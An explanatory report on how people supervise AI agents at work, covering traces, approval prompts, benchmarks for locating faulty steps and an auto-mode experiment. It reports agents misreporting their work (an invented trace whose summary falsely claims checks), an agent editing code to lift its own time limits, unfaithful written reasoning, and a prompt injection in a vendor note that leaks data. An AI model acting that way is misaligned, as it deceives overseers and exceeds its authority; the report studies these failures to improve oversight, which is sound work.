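# Human supervision of AI agents at work: error detection and accountability when people review traces and approve actions

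## What changes when people supervise agents instead of doing the work

Human supervision of AI agents means that software does a piece of work while a person sets its limits, allows or refuses some of its actions, checks the result and is accountable for it. An agent here is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by the company that makes the Claude models, uses a similar definition. A chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier and leave a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent can send the reply, correct the supplier's record and schedule the payment.

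The person or company on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. The organisation that uses the agent in its own work is the deployer, and in an ordinary office the same company is both. Delegation is the grant of authority to the agent, including what it may do, with which credentials and for how long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that this grant goes further than how people already delegate to airbags or route planners. A user who gives an agent a goal also hands over discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow.

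Supervisors see most of this work only through records. The trace is the record of an agent's run that software shows to people or stores for them. It contains the steps, the tool calls (requests to other programs), their results, and the reasons and summaries that the model wrote. It also includes the action log, which the surrounding software produces, not the model. An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Post hoc review means checking an agent's work and trace after the run ends. A supervisor can stop a payment at an approval prompt, but a post hoc reviewer can only discover it and perhaps recover the money.

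Automation gives people different work, not simply less of it. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) traces this finding to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety research that arose in the early 1980s as computers took over the control of safety-critical systems.

### One invoice, handled twice

Suppose a company orders 40 cartons of filters at €120 each. The supplier delivers 36 but bills for 40. The invoice is for €4,800, but the company owes €4,320.

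A clerk compares an invoice with its purchase order, and they agree. She then checks the delivery note, because nobody in her company pays without one, and sees that it lists 36 cartons instead of the 40 she expected. She might already have known about the short delivery, since the warehouse is down the corridor and someone there complained about it on Tuesday. She may also remember that this supplier billed for missing goods in March. Because she types the bank details herself, she would have had a fair chance of noticing a changed account number. She writes to the supplier, pays for 36 cartons, and can explain why if her manager asks.

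Now an agent does the job and the same clerk supervises it. The agent extracts the figures from the invoice, retrieves the purchase order and finds 40 cartons at €120 in both. The ordering system shows the goods as received, and the agent does not open the delivery note. It prepares the transfer, and an approval prompt shows the clerk the supplier's name, the amount and the line "Invoice matches purchase order". All of this is true, but when she approves the payment, the company loses €480 to a silent defect, an error that no failed test, warning or visible fault reveals.

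The clerk used to get chances to notice the error just by doing the work. She came across the number 36 because she had to fetch the note, and she looked at the account number because she had to type it. Nobody had designed these steps as controls, or thought to replace them when the agent took over. As a supervisor, she has not seen the documents. To find out which ones the agent left unopened, she has to search the trace for what is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong figure. She still remembers the dispute in March, but nothing on the screen reminds her of it, and after some years away from the files she may also lose some of her skill.

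She does gain a more complete record, because a good trace lists every file the agent opened, and clerks seldom record everything they looked at. Someone with the time and a reason to check the trace could find the gap.

Suppose the agent skips the delivery note again the next month, but the delivery is complete and the amount is right. Passi and Singh describe a real case of this kind, in which researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the laboratory's tolerance and would have passed. The team found the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps. One case from one laboratory can't show how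 often this happens, but it does show that a correct result is weak evidence of a sound procedure. A supervisor who checks only totals won't learn that the agent skips the delivery note until a month when the omission costs money.

### Judging the reviewer

Suppose the supervisor reviews 200 invoices, 10 of which contain an error. She rejects 14, including 6 of the 10 with errors.

Her catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer detects, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. It doesn't count the correct invoices she held up, so a reviewer who rejected every invoice would reach 100%.

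Her false alarm rate, the share of sound actions or outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects, is 8 out of 190, or about 4%. Each false alarm takes time and delays a supplier who did nothing wrong. A reviewer who approves everything would have a false alarm rate of zero, so the two rates need to be read together.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for either. This supervisor judged 188 of the 200 invoices correctly, which is 94%, but approving all of them without looking would have scored 95%.

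Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing other evidence. The supervisor shows it if she relied on the line reporting a match and didn't open the delivery note, which was one click away. Automation bias can affect even the first approval prompt of the day, whereas approval fatigue is a decline in attention as prompts repeat.

Accountability, the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, is also different from liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. If the finance director asks the supervisor to explain the missing €480 and holds it against her at her next review, she is accountable, whether or not the law requires her to repay it. If the agent sends money to the wrong account and a court orders the company to pay the real supplier as well, the company is liable. Passi and Singh warn that people can remain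 formally accountable for an agent's work after they can no longer see how it reached its decisions. A supervisor whose screen showed a name, a sum and a reassuring line is in roughly that position.

### Four forms of oversight

Supervisors do more than answer approval prompts and review finished work. The best descriptions of their other work come from software development, where agents spread first. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls that Anthropic sampled for its study of autonomy. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily, for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after a run, and sorted the answers into four forms of work. They acknowledge that their questions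 shaped these categories.

Some of the work of supervision happens before the task begins, when developers set instructions and limits for the agent. The researchers call this a priori control. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of standing instructions and regarded it as his most important asset. Others left the default settings alone, and several felt that they had little real control whatever they configured. An accounts department could similarly set a payment cap, a list of approved suppliers and a rule that the agent must open a delivery note before every payment, which would have saved the €480. But the limits developers set depend on the failures they can imagine or have already met, and the same would be true for whoever writes the rules for invoices.

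In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together before the work starts, the developer corrects it, and they break the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer wrote the crucial fragment of code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed. People accept this effort because it leaves them less to review and repair later. It is hard to know how much to spell out, because the agent may miss a requirement that any colleague would infer. For invoices, for example, the plan would have to define what counts as proof of delivery.

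The developers rarely monitored agents in real time by watching them run and stepping in. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning of their own accord, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took abnormally long. Correcting an agent midway worked badly enough that one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers rarely watched because the tasks were small. On production software, they usually handed over jobs that an agent finished within a minute or so.

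That explanation may not last. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Not all users look away, either. Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of its stretches of work and experienced users in about 9%, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a person can notice a stuck program without following its work.

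The developers talked most about post hoc review. They compared old and new versions of the code, ran tests, and sometimes asked a second model to judge the code. They checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Two difficulties came up repeatedly. The developers were unfamiliar with the code because they had not written it, and even changing a font size took one of them a long time. Each correction also required another full review, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

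So they took shortcuts. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent, and Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in this. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was reassured when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents do not share a mistake, and two invoice agents, for example, could both rely on the same misleading status field.

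Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair to people under time pressure, but interviews cannot establish how many errors they miss. The sample is also narrow. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and most of the 17 had generous budgets and years of experience.

According to Passi and Singh, a person must know what an agent can do, see what it is doing and have some control over it to intervene usefully. They say companies that build agents tend to provide the controls but neglect to inform people about the agent's abilities and actions, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

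### How much there is to supervise

The most detailed figures on the volume of this work come from Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026). The study combined personnel records, usage data, calendars and internal messages with interviews of 17 employees. In March 2026, the company's AI agents together worked more hours than its people for the first time. By August, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every employee hour. This ratio excludes agents that run fully on their own, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study by 华尔街见闻. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

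An agent hour and a human hour are not the same amount of work, so the ratios are a better guide to the demands on people's attention than to output. In interactive sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. An idle agent may cost the company very little, and Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy has any value for the business. Employees still felt pressure from the waiting agents. One described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) used for the headline of his Fortune report. An engineer whom Hochstein quotes compared the agents to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

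Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting, which is more than a 40-hour working week. In engineering and research, reading the roughly 6.4 million words would take 424 hours, but a week has only 168. Supervisors there cannot rely on reading everything to make sure they miss nothing.

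Employees have responded partly with "meta-work", the work of managing agents. They build tools that make agents' activity visible, write specifications for runs with several agents, or set one agent to check another. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group.

It is harder to tell whether quality suffered. According to the Korean summary, engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people. That is mildly encouraging, but people reverse only the errors they notice, so this count would not include undetected defects.

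Anthropic is also a single, unusual company. It builds the model, its staff get new versions early, and one employee spoke of constant pressure to use Claude for everything. In an earlier study of its engineers, Anthropic called its own position privileged. But people outside the company also use Claude heavily. Anthropic puts the average among Claude Code users at 20 hours a week.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, gives a wider but shallower view, based on 66 interviews at 58 companies. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. The companies include start-ups, law firms and trucking businesses, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that all are American customers of Anthropic, chosen for variety rather than as a representative sample. Their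 accounts can show that a problem exists outside AI companies, but not how common it is.

The interviews do show a shortage of attention. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech account of them, concludes that the bottleneck is the people who have to check the output. Some of that checking falls on colleagues who never agreed to do it. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account, describes heavy users who gave the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions and left it to work out what they meant. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. Law firms had begun to reorganise review. AI can now write some of the first drafts that used to train junior lawyers, so juniors review those drafts with a senior colleague to ensure they still learn the judgement that checking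 requires.

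## What an agent trace records and what it leaves out

A reviewer who checks an agent's work after the run has little evidence besides the trace. The trace combines four layers from different sources, though on screen it usually looks like one continuous record. Some layers are much better evidence than others.

When the model requests a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and notes the time, tool and inputs in the action log. The model does not write these entries, so they are strong evidence that the call took place. However, they can be too coarse to help a reviewer. If an agent runs a script that changes 200 supplier records, the log may contain one line for the script and none for the records.

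Tool results are what the other programs returned, such as the text of a file, a list of search hits or an error message. The software copies them into the trace, so they reliably show what the agent received, but they are only as accurate as their source. In the case of the missing filters, the ordering system listed goods as received when they had never arrived, and even a perfect trace would have included that mistake.

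The written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, is text the model generates before it acts. It can reveal doubts and alternatives that appear nowhere else. The software stores this text exactly, but the text may not accurately explain why the agent acted.

The summary is the model's closing message to the user. It is short and easy to read, so people are tempted to read nothing else. But the model can leave out a failed step or describe an attempt as a success.

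Readers cannot always tell from a display which layer they are seeing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who ordered food through a web-browsing agent. The participant believed the on-screen log, which showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

### A sample trace

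Suppose the company from the earlier example asks its agent to prepare payment for 25 cartons of filters at €120 each, provided that a delivery note confirms their arrival. The trace, invented here, might look like this:

| Step | Time | Layer | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Log and result | Open invoice: 25 cartons, €3,000 |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Log and result | Open purchase order: 25 cartons at €120 |
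| 3 | 09:14:09 | Log and result | Search delivery notes by order number: 0 results |
| 4 | 09:14:13 | Reasoning | "No note under this number. The order status should show whether the goods came." |
| 5 | 09:14:16 | Log and result | Read order status: "received" |
| 6 | 09:14:22 | Log and result | Message warehouse to ask for confirmation: error, not delivered |
| 7 | 09:14:30 | Log and result | Create payment of €3,000: waiting for approval |
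| 8 | 09:14:34 | Summary | "I checked the invoice against the purchase order and the delivery note, and confirmed receipt with the warehouse. The payment is ready." |

The log contradicts the summary on two points. The agent never saw a delivery note, because the search at step 3 returned nothing. The warehouse didn't confirm anything either, because the message at step 6 never reached it. A reviewer can find both errors in a minute by looking for the log entry that supports each claim, but someone who reads only the last line has no reason to look.

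The reasoning at step 4 reveals more than the summary does. It shows that the agent replaced the evidence the company had asked for with something weaker. The agent also assumed that "received" means somebody counted the cartons. A warehouse worker may have done so, or the ordering system may change the status automatically on the planned delivery date. The trace doesn't show which happened, because it records the status the system returned but not how that status was set.

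The log proves the summary false, but all 25 cartons may still be on the shelf. To find out, the reviewer has to look outside the trace and call the warehouse.

### How software stores a run

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, is developing conventions for recording agents' runs. The basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with its start and end times. Each span has its own identifier and carries the identifier of the span that started it, so software can rebuild the run as a tree. All spans from one run share a trace identifier. Part of the invoice run could look like this, with shortened identifiers:

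```
invoke_agent invoice-agent          id a1   parent –    09:14:01–09:14:35
  execute_tool find_delivery_note   id b1   parent a1   09:14:09–09:14:10
  chat model-x                      id b2   parent a1   09:14:11–09:14:15
  execute_tool read_order_status    id b3   parent a1   09:14:16–09:14:17
```

The top span covers the whole run. The spans below it cover the tool calls and the model call that produced the reasoning at step 4. The span names follow patterns that Honeycomb, a monitoring company, lists in its documentation.

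OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the record of a call to an agent to include the operation and the model's provider. The agent's name, identifier and version should also be included when available. These help to show which agent acted, but not who authorised it. The agent's instructions and the messages it received are "Opt-In", so a company has them only if it chooses to record them. There are good reasons to be cautious about doing so, since messages can contain personal data and take up a lot of space. But a company could follow the conventions and still have a log that shows when the agent called the model and how much text passed between them, but not what the agent read.

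In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how missing information in traces affects error detection. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had an AI investigator look for the step at which each run went wrong. It found the right step in 30% of runs with complete traces, but in only 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system's setup.

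The format is also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new way of storing chat history and a new name for the field that identifies the provider. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. Recording which version produced a log would therefore help anyone who needs to read it years later.

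A log in a common format can still be altered, so it has to be kept where the agent cannot edit it. Passi and Singh report that the AI Scientist, a research agent that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024, ran into time limits on its experiments during testing. It tried to edit the code to extend the limits when it should have made the experiments faster. An agent with that kind of access could also edit a log file in the same folder. A safer design has separate software write the log, using credentials the agent lacks, and immediately send each entry to a store where entries can be added but not changed.

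People can tamper with logs too, and a hash chain makes this detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes "not delivered" to "delivered" at step 6, the hash stored at step 7 no longer matches. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the company should regularly deposit the latest one with somebody else. The chain only detects changes made after the software has written an entry, so it doesn't reveal an order status that was false when it was recorded.

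### What leaves no entry

A trace records only the actions the agent took, not the ones it could have taken. In the invoice run, the agent could have searched for the delivery note by supplier or date, or asked the employee who placed the order. The trace doesn't list these options, so the reviewer has to know the work well enough to think of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw the same problem when participants asked an agent for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent did not scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible, so the resulting file could list real recipes but be incomplete.

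When an agent looks for information and doesn't find it, the trace records the search, but the entry is ambiguous. "0 results" at step 3 could mean that no delivery note exists or that the warehouse files its notes under a different number. Summaries also tend to omit failed searches. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think reviewers need help with several things, including failed searches, sources nobody opened, and decisions that mattered but seemed too minor to justify interrupting the user.

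Assumptions fall into that last group. The agent accepted an order status in place of a delivery note without asking whether it could, and a reviewer can see this only because the model happened to write a sentence about it. A company can make some of these gaps easier to see by listing in advance the entries that every run must contain. If every payment run must include an entry showing that the agent opened the delivery note, a simple program can detect when that entry is missing.

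### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the action

Step 4 is useful to a reviewer only if such text is related to the agent's choices. Recent experiments suggest that it is related to them but describes them incompletely.

Experiments that swap an agent's written reasoning give grounds for taking that reasoning seriously. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a file management test in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, followed the reasoning it was given even when that reasoning contradicted the facts. The researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked, then gave the model the reasoning written for the other history. With reasoning that treated the file as unlocked, the model moved the locked file in 39 pairs. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the model's action changed in at most two pairs.

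Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied when an agent settles on a move. Their agent, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a maze drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, pass a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. In the median decision, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model committed to a move in writing. In all but one of these, its preference had settled before that passage, typically 523 tokens (fragments of words) earlier.

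In the second half of such a text, a reader may see options still being discussed after the outcome has stopped changing. The discussion could still be genuine, because the preference switched six times on average before it settled, and the researchers could identify the settling point only in hindsight. Transplanted reasoning also redirected the maze agent's moves. But in three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model had walked into a wall, even though it correctly reported that the wall blocked its way when they asked.

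Written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In a common test, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which models trained to reason mentioned their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time. Written reasoning seems more reliable on hard tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, although models can go on writing long after their answer is fixed.

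This makes the agent's written reasoning more useful to a reviewer when it reveals a problem than when it reveals none. "No note under this number" is a good reason to check the delivery, but a reviewer who sees no such warning may still need to check. The swap and maze experiments used small models in artificial settings, so their exact figures may not hold for the agents that companies use. Asking the agent afterwards why it did something gives even weaker evidence. Passi and Singh call this a poor and possibly harmful substitute for an audit, because a coherent explanation can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

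### Finding the faulty step automatically

If people are slow to read traces, software might at least point them to the error. Two benchmarks from 2025 test this. One of them, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The system being tested receives the task and the trace, and has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have let the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, and another compares two rankings at step 16 and overlooks the film *Demon Slayer*. The decisive step is step 16, even though the wrong count appears in the answer at step 19.

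*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, in which experts marked 841 errors. A system tested on it has to locate the errors and assign each to the right category. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Some of the traces were too long for the models to take in at once.

Scores have risen since, but they depend heavily on the kind of failure. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, uses errors that its makers deliberately inserted into runs, while TraceElephant, the collection by Chen and colleagues, uses errors that arose naturally. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on both.

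| Benchmark | Errors | Method from | Right step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Natural | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs | Inserted | Deng and colleagues | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs | Inserted | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant, 218 runs | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Natural | Chen and colleagues | 30.3% |

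The fall from 90.9% to 27.1% is probably due in part to the difference between artificial and real errors. The method ranks steps by patterns of words and characters, so it could benefit from any telltale wording that an inserted error leaves behind. *CatchBench* (2026), another benchmark, includes a check for this kind of leak. Runs are also longer in TraceElephant, averaging 27 steps against about six in Who&When Pro, which makes a lucky guess far less likely. The method also had many more examples to learn from in Who&When Pro.

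Near misses are more common than the table suggests. When Deng and colleagues gave current models only the whole trace from Who&When and asked for the decisive step, the models found it in just 15% to 18% of runs but came within three steps in 61% to 73%, which could save a reviewer a good deal of reading. Deng and colleagues' own method, which first maps how each step used the results of earlier ones, found the exact step in 52.7% of runs and came within three steps in 71.7%. Long coding tasks remain harder. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which counts an answer as correct if it is up to three steps early, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.3% on runs from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

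Sometimes there is no clear right answer about which agent or step caused a failure. Before TraceElephant's experts discussed their verdicts, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The benchmark's rules also shift the fault to a later checker if that checker was supposed to catch the error, while under the Who&When definition the fault could stay with the agent that made the mistake.

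Every run in Who&When and TraceElephant is a known failure, which gives the tested systems an advantage over a supervisor who reads a plausible invoice summary without knowing whether there is an error to find. The 30.3% score in TraceElephant also depends on giving the system the correct answer to the task, and falls to 26.1% without it.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) comes closer to that situation. People judged 100 runs by an agent acting as a personal assistant, checking each run against an average of 26 written requirements. The agent had failed to meet about 30% of the requirements. The researchers' verifier, Sauron, looks up the source for every claim and rejects any claim without one, such as a statement that the agent had emailed a report when the trace contains no such email. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet requirements, and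 94% of its objections were correct. The whole test cost about $3 per run.

Comparing Sauron with other verifiers shows how much the layers help. The verifiers were scored on F1, which combines the share of problems found with the share of objections that were right. Sauron scored 0.96, while a verifier that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65. One that could inspect the resulting files and data, but not the trace, scored 0.92. On requirements about how the agent had worked, the verifier that inspected files and data scored 0.90, against 0.97 for Sauron.

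These figures are impressive, but they depend on someone first writing the 26 requirements. If nobody at the filter company writes down that a delivery note must exist, a verifier of this kind has no requirement that would make it check for one. Sauron also beat the benchmark's own judge on TRAIL, which has no such task-specific lists. But scores on TRAIL are hard to compare across papers, because Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of marked errors that a system finds, whereas *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) measures the share of a system's reported errors that are real.

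### Reconstructing a run in the laboratory

Passi and Singh observed biologists and computer scientists working with AI agents, in fieldwork that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. The scientists set a task, let the agent run and examined the outputs, traces and logs afterwards, rather than watching it continuously.

Agent traces are long, and the plans, tool calls, memory and context the model received may all be in different places. Passi and Singh cite another study, in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 29 minutes to read the messages and might still not learn why the agents had chosen a tool or dropped a constraint.

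Even reviewers who read the whole trace need a standard to compare it with. The team could recognise the shortcut with the single fly because it knew how the laboratory computes its averages. To someone without that knowledge, the same steps could look like an efficient solution.

Another task required an agent to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, first checked a plot of the left and right legs' positions. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so the plot should show two opposite waves. If it doesn't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds and doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote about its work.

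A reviewer who checked only the final plot would miss one error that the team knew about. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs without an error and the waves still alternate. To find the mistake, a reviewer needs the intermediate files as well as the final plot, and has to know how each language counts.

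Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to let users click on any part of an output and see the steps behind it. They advise deployers to settle their access to logs and the vendor's retention period before adopting an agent. Otherwise, a company investigating a failure may depend on the vendor's goodwill to see what happened.

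## Approving actions one at a time

An approval prompt, unlike a trace, lets the supervisor prevent a mistake. It is the simplest and most common safeguard on agents, but it depends on a person noticing the rare request that should be refused.

### From the request to the answer

In Claude Code's manual mode, the model requests a tool call, and the surrounding software checks the call against a set of rules before running it. According to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without the user's approval. When the agent tries to run a command or modify a file, the software pauses it and asks the user. An invoice agent built this way would open the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note without asking, but would need approval before transferring the money.

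Products differ in what they show users when asking them to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial systems, found that ChatGPT Actions and Manus by default asked "Allow this action?" without any context, so users were largely guessing. Claude Code showed the raw command, which technical users can judge but most others can't. Some products show more, such as a preview of the changed lines or a plan of the whole job, but these displays come with file edits and plans, while most prompts concern single commands.

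Even a user who understands a command may not know what it will do. The command "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 incident reports. Uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of them, and 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

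The user can usually allow the action, refuse it, or allow it and tell the software not to ask again. A refusal alone doesn't show what the user objects to. For example, a clerk who refuses a transfer may object to the amount, or to paying at all before the delivery note arrives. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that tools let people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach.

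"Don't ask again" creates a standing permission. The software saves a rule and runs any later call that matches it without a prompt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) advises developers to store these rules on disk so that they persist after a restart. Otherwise users must approve the same operations in every session, grow tired of it, and end up approving everything automatically.

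A rule's risk depends on how much it covers. Permission to run a code formatter covers one narrow job, while permission to run any command that starts with "python" covers every program anyone could write in that language, including one that deletes a folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule for shell commands in June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules so broad that they amounted to the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Many actions therefore never produce a prompt, so statistics on how people answer prompts leave them out.

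Rules set in advance can also leave most decisions to prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, including spending money and reading private information. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions it was asked about, so "ask" gave little protection here, even though it looks like a cautious choice. The group that answered every prompt approved 40.3%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the rule-writers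 were prompted only about actions they had marked "ask", and the reason for the gap can't be determined from this study.

### When every step looks acceptable

An approval prompt describes one action, but the reason to refuse it may come from several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the outside auditor may receive only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send email, and the prompt shows an unremarkable file name but not what the file contains.

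The researchers tested how much more information a prompt would need to show. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and assigned each person to one of four displays.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
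| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from extra information. Arranging the same facts around their consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was also consistent with no effect. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would also need more time, about 55 minutes for the most detailed version compared with 27 for the short one. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so the study can't show whether people would still read the longer display at the hundredth prompt.

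### The experiment with 1,053 testers

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began replacing manual prompts with auto mode as Claude Code's default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in the user's place. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual prompts.

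Anthropic supported the change with an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command.

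The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode had let through. By subtraction, both let 110 commands through.

Testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

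Approval fatigue may well explain this decline, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, part of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than how long they had been working.

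The early figure is more troubling because about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early in the session, when fatigue from the session can explain only a small part of the failures. A recorded approval doesn't show why a tester approved the command. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. Others may have read the command without recognising the danger, or recognised it and assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm.

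That last possibility is the main reason to doubt that 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, and because they were hired, they had a reason to finish the session and little reason to investigate an odd request. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, and a planted command that doesn't fit the task should be easier to notice than a plausible mistake. The experiment can't separate these effects.

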